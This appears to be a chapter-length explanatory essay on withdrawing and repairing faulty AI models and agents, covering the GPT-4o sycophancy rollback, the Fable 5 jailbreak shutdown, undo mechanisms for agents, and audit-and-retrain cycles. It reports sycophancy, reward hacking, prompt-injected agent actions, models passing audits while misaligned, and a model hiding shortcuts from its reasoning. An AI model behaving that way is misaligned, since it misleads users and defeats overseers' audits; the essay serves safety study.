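OpenAI's best-known rollback removed a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

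The update did well in most tests, including OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and people liked it in a trial with a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that users in the trial were more likely to come back every day. This New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

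The people who objected had talked to the model at length. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its expert testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because of the good results with users. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

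The user trial was a form of staged release, and it failed because it measured whether users liked the model. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model scores well when the developer counts thumbs-up ratings and return visits. A trial ten times as long would probably have given the developer the same result and more confidence in it.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. It began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours over it to avoid disrupting the service. The first remedy came about three days after the first users got the update, and the complete one after about five. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy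 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI did not want to go back further, because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. It kept this line of models as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

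The rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done or come to believe after talking to the model. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't simply be attributed to the April update, which was online for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But they show the kind of harm that remains after a company restores the old model.

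OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to holding back a release over behavior problems, even when its metrics look good. Both measures rely on prediction, which had failed in this case. The company also plans to let volunteers try some models and give feedback before general release.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was limited to selected organizations, which could use it to find and repair flaws.

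Two days later, Amazon called officials to report that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

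The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But nobody had prepared a reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. In the terms of the earlier table, an order to restrict certain users led to a shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need controls that can identify such users.

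The government's defenders make three main points. The presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, so the administration reluctantly acted (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the National Security Agency had examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could get past the safeguards. A person familiar with the matter also told Albergotti that officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the order.

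Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It considered the jailbreak narrow because the technique had revealed only a few simple, already known flaws. It later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything.

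If those tests are right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, because they could have done the same things with another model. The tests are Anthropic's own, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. The best argument for the order is that only filters kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so finding one way around them was a reason to look for more serious ones. That would justify an urgent investigation but, on the public evidence, hardly a worldwide shutdown. Officials may, however, have known more about the suspected Chinese access than they disclosed.

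On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had built the new filter, and both models returned on July 1. It was still largely unclear who had been right. The government could point to a repair that Anthropic had at first thought unnecessary. But by Anthropic's account, the government's own testers had called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

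One problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on what it added to existing tools, and the two sides could have discussed its severity score before considering a shutdown.

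### What made the two withdrawals possible

Both companies could withdraw their models because customers used them over the internet and never had a copy. The companies still had to know where every copy ran, which is harder when other companies also serve the model. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through three cloud companies and had to restore access there separately.

The companies also had older models to replace the ones they withdrew. Anthropic's customers could use the slightly older Opus 4.8, which the company was not ordered to remove. OpenAI had the March version of GPT-4o, whose faults show that a saved version can have problems that its original tests missed. A developer that wants to roll back safely should know which of its old models it would trust today, and keep enough computers ready to run one for all its users.

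Someone must also be willing and authorized to act. OpenAI's managers themselves decided on the rollback within a weekend, when users were complaining loudly and would welcome it. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 on Friday morning but saw no good reason to, and the government had to use its legal powers. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Few AI companies would give every employee the power to cut off hundreds of millions of people, but they could give it to the security team on duty.

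Finally, customers have to be able to manage without the model. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. Earlier withdrawals were easy for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its scientific model Galactica after three days. They worry that companies would hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that was built into many other products.

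### How dependence raises the price

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a developer has an unconfirmed alarm and must decide whether to switch the model off while it investigates. Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, h the harm per hour if it is, and c the cost to everyone of an hour without the model. Switching off is worthwhile if p × h is greater than c, or

p > c / h

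If a genuine fault would do $1 million of harm an hour and an outage costs $50,000 an hour, the developer should switch the model off when there is more than a 5 percent chance that the alarm is genuine. If hospitals and shops have built the model into their work a year later, and an outage then costs $500,000 an hour, the developer should wait until the chance exceeds 50 percent, even though the fault would do as much harm as before. A company that counts only its own lost sales and ignores harm to outsiders will wait even longer.

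OpenAI learned how much users had come to depend on its models in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The removal was a product decision, not an emergency measure. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Sam Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

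In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest. In about 13 percent, users described depending on GPT-4o for work, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business." In about 27 percent, users expressed emotional attachment to it, often as a companion or friend. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to demand rights and a say in such decisions. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same.

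Users' attachment to a model is a particular problem for a reactive strategy because the model's faults can create it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o's April update because it flattered users, and the model's agreeable manner was part of what the protesters missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without any intention on the model's part, because users who like a harmful trait will defend the model that has it.

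Advance notice makes a withdrawal easier. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, while keeping it available to software developers for the time being. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is still a few hundred thousand people. Users kept protesting. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme, found that they also argued about the length of notice and whether the replacements were ready.

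Platformer recommends several months' notice for ordinary retirements, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. In an emergency, a developer therefore has to rely on arrangements it made earlier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts should require safety-critical customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or a human operator. They also advise developers to exempt emergencies from any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise, a company may be tempted to bring a dangerous model back too soon to avoid paying penalties.

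### Why nobody can take back open weights

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can delete the files from its website, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and share copies. It can't monitor their use, cap their requests or close their accounts. It can publish a repaired version, but the people it most wants to stop have no reason to install it. They can also remove any filter that came with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because most of the restrictions would be unenforceable. The developer of a closed model has the same problem if someone steals the weights.

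Cloud companies that rent out powerful computers still have some control over a released model. Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of hardware, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help detect a dangerous service, identify who runs it and switch it off. This could limit large-scale use, but it would do little to stop a small group from running a copy on its own machines, which may be enough to commit a serious crime.

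Open models also limit how long withdrawing a closed model is useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open model about six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. If that gap also applies to Mythos 5, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills around the turn of the year, whatever Anthropic or the government does with the original. A withdrawal in June would then have given the owners of vulnerable software about half a year to find and repair the flaws that such a model would exploit.

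## Undoing what an AI agent has done

Restoring an older version of a model does not repair what the newer one did. If the company behind the office agent goes back to last month's version, the deletions stop, but the deleted backups stay deleted. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) lists ways to undo changes to an agent, such as switching back to earlier model weights, and notes that none of them can take back answers users have already received.

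*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's context, meaning the information it has gathered during a task, from the state of the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the world.

Resetting only the agent's context can make things worse. Suppose an agent pays a $500 deposit and then crashes, and the developer restores it to the moment before the payment. The agent doesn't know it has paid, so it pays again. A bank might reject an exact repeat as a duplicate, but *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that a restored agent writes a slightly different request the second time. The developer therefore needs a record of payments that survives the reset, and the agent has to check it before paying.

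### The saga pattern

Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A database normally locks the records involved in a transaction until it is complete, and discards every change if something fails. This works well for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a task that takes hours would keep anyone else who needs those records waiting. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. If they don't all succeed, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

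If the first k steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, T_k, C_k, …, C₂, C₁

where C₁ compensates for T₁, and so on. The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

The drawback is that each step can become final before the whole saga does, as Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) explain in *ACTA*. Other people can therefore see a step's result and act on it before the system compensates for that step.

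Several research groups have adapted the pattern to AI agents. In the SagaLLM system, a language model writes the compensating steps while it plans the task, according to Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *POLAR*.

Suppose an agent organizes a workshop in four steps, and an employee then notices that it chose the wrong date. The compensating steps run from the bottom of the table to the top.

| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
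|---|---|---|
| Edit the shared schedule | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if nobody has edited it since |
| Book a room | Cancel the booking | A $50 cancellation fee |
| Pay a $500 deposit | Request a refund | A loss of up to $500 if the venue refuses |
| Email 40 guests | Send a correction | Train tickets that guests have already bought |

If the payment had failed instead, the agent would only have had to cancel the room and restore the schedule, and no guest would have heard the wrong date. This is a good reason to put the steps that are hardest to undo last, as Zhai and colleagues also recommend.

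If the venue refuses a refund, the saga pattern provides no further way to recover. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that the system should then let the user decide what to do, since it can't roll the booking back. Here, the user might have to choose between moving the workshop to the wrong date and giving up the deposit. The paper also warns that making most of a task easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the rest, presumably by making them less careful.

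An automatic system also needs a policy for tools with no known compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes such tools have no side effects. Printing, for example, can't be undone, and an error message every time an agent printed something would be a nuisance. But if a developer forgets to register a compensating step for a payment tool, the system will assume that payments have no side effects.

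### Five classes and an approval gate

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead treat an unknown action as irreversible unless a trusted description of the tool indicates otherwise. They sort actions into five classes. The last column applies these classes to the workshop.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Search for rooms |
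| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the full earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private schedule after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a room with a $50 cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay a deposit that the venue may or may not refund |
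| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Email the guests |

R3 also covers changes to passwords, access rights, physical objects and the availability of a service. The class depends on both the tool and what the agent asks it to do, so a database tool may be R0 when it reads a record and R4 when it deletes one.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In draft labels, they rated 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable kept that label. The review was not independent, but it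 suggests that an action can easily look more reversible than it is.

Waghmare and Sufi's approval gate uses these classes before the agent acts. By default, it requires a person's approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the rest to the software's usual permissions. To prevent leaks, once an agent has read data, the gate treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

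The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted where the gate would have asked. In 29 runs, an attacker had got the agent to do something harmful and the researchers could identify which action caused it. The gate would have asked about all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak.

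The gate would also have interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs 1,904 times, nine times more than the simple rule. That is about 1.6 requests per task, so an office that gives its agent 300 such tasks a day would get about 470 requests daily. The replay can't show whether anybody would have refused the harmful requests.

Refusing all such actions has drawbacks too, because the agent may complete fewer tasks. Kang and colleagues built a gate, POLAR, that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is too low. They tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With the gate, four of the six models did better at the airline tasks, but only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business improved. One of the stronger models' scores in the shop fell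 from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so they show the gate's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits.

### Testing the undo button

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether supposed undo procedures work. In the simplest test, an agent edited a text file and the researchers restored a saved copy. This worked every time if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. If a colleague had added a paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy erased that paragraph too.

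A more careful procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

They found a worse error in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project. The usual command for undoing the latest saved version normally worked. But when a colleague had saved another version after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the project history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was not lost.

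In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but destroyed the new row. The recovery would look perfect if a developer only compared the database before the agent acted with the database after the deletion, so the developer also has to check that work done since the mistake has survived.

Recovery can depend on details that an agent's developer may never have considered. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor.

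These were small scripted tests, and the researchers chose the procedures because they might fail. We can't estimate from them how often undoing fails in practice, but they are a good reason to rehearse a recovery before relying on it.

### Measuring how reversible a task is

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into only four classes. Its idempotent actions, which change nothing in the world, correspond to R0. Its reversible, compensable and irreversible actions correspond roughly to R1, R2 and R4. It has no separate class for recoveries that need outside help.

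The two papers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count any message to outsiders as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. The first view is reasonable if the email gave a wrong date, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of employees' salaries to outsiders.

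Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = tools whose effects are idempotent or exactly reversible / all tools available for the task

Suppose the workshop agent can search for rooms, read calendars, edit the schedule, book, pay and send email. Three of its six tools are in the first two classes, so ρ = 0.5. Replacing the email tool with one that only saves drafts would raise ρ to about 0.67.

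The developer can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it is a crude guide to risk. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking n steps can be expected to take at least (1 − ρ)n that are hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such steps at least in proportion to their number. In 100 steps, the workshop agent might search 90 times and send one email, although the formula gives at least 50 steps that are hard or impossible to undo. The ratio also gives a $5 payment the same weight as a $5 million one.

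The main conclusion is sounder, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. Once an agent has taken a step that somebody needs to undo, no amount of intelligence removes the work of undoing it. A developer can reduce that work only by changing the tools or the order of the steps.

They then looked for the most efficient way to recover when a user changes an instruction halfway through a task. Under their assumptions, the agent should go back to just before the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instruction, and keep all the work before it. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and threw away 0.8 steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored about the same, 3.17, but threw away 11.4 steps. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79, so even a complete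 restart didn't make up for learning about the change late.

### AIR: agents that repair their own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system, described in *AIR*, that takes an agent through most of the reactive cycle without human help. A developer writes rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies a tool, a condition to check after the agent uses that tool, and a remedy. For example, one rule requires a household robot to check after every pour whether any liquid has landed on an electrical appliance.

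If the robot has poured coffee on a television, AIR instructs it to switch the television off to contain the danger, and then to clean up to restore a safe state. The robot abandons its original task, then writes a new rule against similar plans. AIR checks later plans against this rule before the robot acts.

The researchers tested AIR with agents based on GPT-5. They gave 750 risky tasks to a programming agent, 250 to a robot in a simulated home and 210 to a web-browsing agent. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed to carry them out. The table shows the total results by category.

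| | Programming | Household | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 of 122 considered repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Time to check and repair | 17 seconds | 31 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Extra time on safe tasks | not reported | 44% | 40% |

The repair rate for the programming agent looks perfect because the researchers excluded 18 of the 25 incident categories as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. Those categories contained 445 of the 567 incidents, or 78 percent. Somebody could presumably still correct a few of these incidents, such as faulty code that nobody has used yet, but in most cases AIR could only try to stop the same thing from happening again.

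The agents were worse at repairs when they had to work out what to do without the written remedies. In the paper's comparison, the household repair rate fell from 92 to 81 percent and the browser rate from 98 to 77 percent. Responses also took about 30 percent longer. The 98 percent apparently leaves out the three browser incidents that AIR failed to detect, so the true difference in the browser rate is probably smaller.

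To test whether the rules prevented repeated mistakes, the researchers ran the same tasks three times, the first time without any of these rules. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 programming tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. Because the tasks did not change, the results are strong evidence that an agent can avoid repeating a mistake, but weaker evidence that it can avoid similar ones.

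AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. The extra time its checks take is a more obvious drawback, although Xiao and colleagues suggest that a smaller, faster model could do them in parallel.

The results depend on foresight too, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85 percent for programming and 89 percent for browsing. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as telling the agent to restore a file that no longer existed. AIR also relies on the agent to report its own incidents. That is reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but an agent that hides its actions could report that nothing is wrong.

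### When other people have already acted

The longer a mistake lasts, the more people and programs rely on it. Suppose one agent enters a price of $10 instead of $100, and another sends 200 customers a quote based on it. Correcting the price takes a second, but the company still has to withdraw the quotes, and some customers may have accepted. To find everything that needs repair, the company has to know which people and programs used the wrong price, and an ordinary backup doesn't record that.

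*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to postpone a meeting by a day. It should change the calendar and the announcement but leave a booked flight alone, and a colleague may ask for another date while it is working. In the paper's system, TaskVM, the user lists what should change and what must stay the same. A separate model checks the result on the screen, and if a colleague changes something meanwhile, TaskVM reports the conflict instead of overwriting the change.

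In a study, 37 participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and trusted the agent more. The agent's results were the same in both conditions. The extra trust may reflect better information, but it could also make people less watchful.

Approving actions one at a time can miss a problem that arises only from their combination. Tallam (2026) warns in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a series of individually permitted actions can change a business process in a way nobody authorized. For example, an agent might move customers to a new contract one at a time. Each change could look routine and easy to reverse, but eventually the company would have no staff left who could administer the old contract.

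*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found that they concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". These agents need rollback more than most agents do, because a false note in an agent's memory can influence its decisions for months.

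### Which actions need approval first

Asking for approval makes sense when the harm that would remain after the best available repair is large enough to justify the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss that would remain after repair and c the cost of a review. Approval is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Suppose the agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer catches 80 percent of these mistakes, and each review costs $1 of the reviewer's time. Approval is worth its cost if the remaining loss from a mistake would exceed $1,250. It isn't worth it for the room booking, which has a $50 cancellation fee. It is for the email if ten guests would each lose $150 on a train ticket, for a total of $1,500.

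Frequent requests for approval of trivial actions encourage automation bias, which lowers q. If q falls to 10 percent, asking for approval is worthwhile only for losses above $10,000. A company can keep q high by giving the agent a budget for small compensable actions, such as $200 a day in possible cancellation fees, and having it ask for approval only when it would exceed that budget.

Whether the agent needs approval also depends on time. It can make a payment without asking if the bank holds the payment for longer than the company needs to contain a mistake. An instant transfer of the same amount needs approval, because the money will be gone before anyone reacts.

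By this standard, an agent should ask before it sends confidential information outside the company, makes a large payment that takes effect at once, or deletes the only copy of something valuable. It should also ask before changing who has access to a system or switching off a service that people depend on, even if someone could reverse the change later, because the harm can begin immediately.

The office agent can go on deleting files without asking, provided the company keeps them for thirty days in a folder the agent has no permission to empty. If the agent needs that space as well, a person should look through the folder before it is emptied.

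## Catching a misaligned model, rewinding and retraining

Restoring files and refunding deposits does not change the agent. If training has given it aims its developers did not intend, it will probably find new ways to do damage, so they also have to repair the model.

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes aligning models, or getting them to pursue the aims their developers intended, by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers along bowling alley gutters that help beginners hit some pins even when they aim badly. Bowman expects the first attempts at alignment to go wrong, and developers can't yet tell in advance whether a training method will produce an aligned model. He therefore wants them to concentrate on noticing when it hasn't and trying again.

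### The training cycle

Bowman writes about "early AGI" systems, which would match human experts in at least some important fields and could take over much of AI safety research. His cycle has seven steps.

1. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant.
2. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, to be helpful, harmless and honest.
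3. At several points during fine-tuning, it audits the model with many methods at once, such as trying to provoke bad behavior and examining the model's internal activity.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer quickly looks for the approximate cause.
5. It rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes the training and tries again.
6. It repeats this until the audits find nothing more. If the same failures keep coming back, it changes the plan.
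7. It begins to release the model, inside the company and outside, but keeps monitoring it and returns to step 4 if a serious warning sign appears.

To find the cause, developers can read the training records, compare saved versions of the model or run small experiments. In an easy case, they may find a badly designed reward in one automatically graded task, or a batch of mislabeled data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace some guesswork.

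Bowman gives a small example from Anthropic's work. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking in programming tasks, so the company adjusted the fine-tuning. This helped only partly, and the released model still took enough shortcuts to frustrate some programmers.

OpenAI skipped the fifth step in July 2026, when it rebuilt its software store but kept using a research model whose training had overlapped with the agents' message board. Under Bowman's plan, OpenAI would have gone back to a version of the model from before the message board existed.

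### What the plan assumes

Bowman's most important premise is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irreparable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. He also assumes that ordinary training may produce a misaligned model, but that existing methods, used well, can produce an aligned one. His last premise is that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to predict reliably whether a particular attempt will succeed.

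The plan needs all of these premises. If training always worked, the audits would find nothing, and if it never worked, the cycle would go on forever or end with a model that had fooled the auditors.

Bowman's plan reacts to training failures, but most of the failures it catches are caught before the model is released to the public. Release therefore still depends on the prediction that a model that passed its audits will behave well in use. Examining a finished model is easier than predicting what a training method will produce, and a fault found in an audit has usually harmed nobody yet.

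In April 2025, Bowman knew of essentially no cases of accidental misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he could not have known about undiscovered cases. But later events fit his claim fairly well. OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update the day after his essay appeared, and a test for sycophancy would probably have exposed the fault if the company had run one.

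Bowman admits that his approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments that a model is safe. He also limits it to systems of about human-expert ability. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety may evade checks in ways that no human tester thought of, so passing them would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### What passing an audit is worth

Let a be the probability that a training run produces an aligned model, m the probability that a misaligned model passes the audits, and f the probability that an aligned model fails them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model is misaligned is

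(1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a(1 − f)]

Suppose a developer did 1,000 training runs with a = 0.2, m = 0.01 and f = 0.1. It would get 200 aligned models, of which 180 would pass, and 800 misaligned ones, of which 8 would pass. So 8 of the 188 passing models, or about 4 percent, would be misaligned. The table varies a and m and keeps f at 0.1.

| a | m | Passing models that are misaligned | Average number of runs until one passes |
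|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 4% | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 35% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 64% | 2 |

Audits that miss only one misaligned model in a hundred still leave a 35 percent risk if the training rarely works. Worse audits also let a developer get a passing model sooner, so a developer whose second attempt passes can't tell from this whether its training is good or its audits are bad.

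For the same reason, the share of tests a model passes means little on its own. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60 percent than if it is 99 percent. A sensitivity of 60 percent corresponds to m = 0.4, the last row of the table.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If developers throw away each model that fails and start afresh, a model that passes on the twentieth attempt is no more likely to be misaligned than one that passes on the first, as long as the runs are independent and a, m and f stay the same.

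*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains this with a story about two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence until she finds someone who can, and who therefore probably speaks French. Bob puts his sentence on a poster around the corner, so anyone can look up the translation before reaching him. A developer who only discards models that fail a misalignment test is like Alice, and one who trains models to pass it is like Bob. In the post's example, training produces an aligned model 10 percent of the time and the test is right 90 percent of the time. Discarding the failures then gives an aligned model half the time, while training against the test probably leaves the chance at around 10 percent.

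*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects that real attempts are not independent. The same community invents the training methods and uses much the same data, so every failure is evidence that a is lower than the developer hoped. If a developer thinks a is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02, with m = 0.01 and f = 0.1, a model that passes on the first attempt has an 8 percent chance of being misaligned. A model that passes only after ten failures has a 19 percent chance, because the failures have made the lower value of a more likely.

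Rewinding probably makes the attempts even more alike. Bowman's developer goes back only as far as necessary, so successive models share their pretraining and perhaps much of their fine-tuning. If the fault comes from a part they share, they will all have it. Retraining from scratch would avoid some of this, but in the reply's example each full training run costs $10 billion, and at a = 0.02 the developer would need 36 runs on average. Bowman concedes that the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time to repeat the cycle.

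### Retraining that teaches a model to pass

A developer who follows Bowman's cycle changes the training in response to the failure, rather than drawing another model at random. The change can remove the cause of the failure, which raises a, or only the symptom, which raises m, and the warning sign disappears in both cases.

Suppose that a stays at 0.2 and each round of retraining doubles m, starting from 0.01. By the sixth run, m is 0.32, and 59 percent of the models that pass at that stage are misaligned. The real effect of each round is unknown and could be far smaller, but a developer who looks only at audit results wouldn't notice it.

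Google found this kind of damage in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

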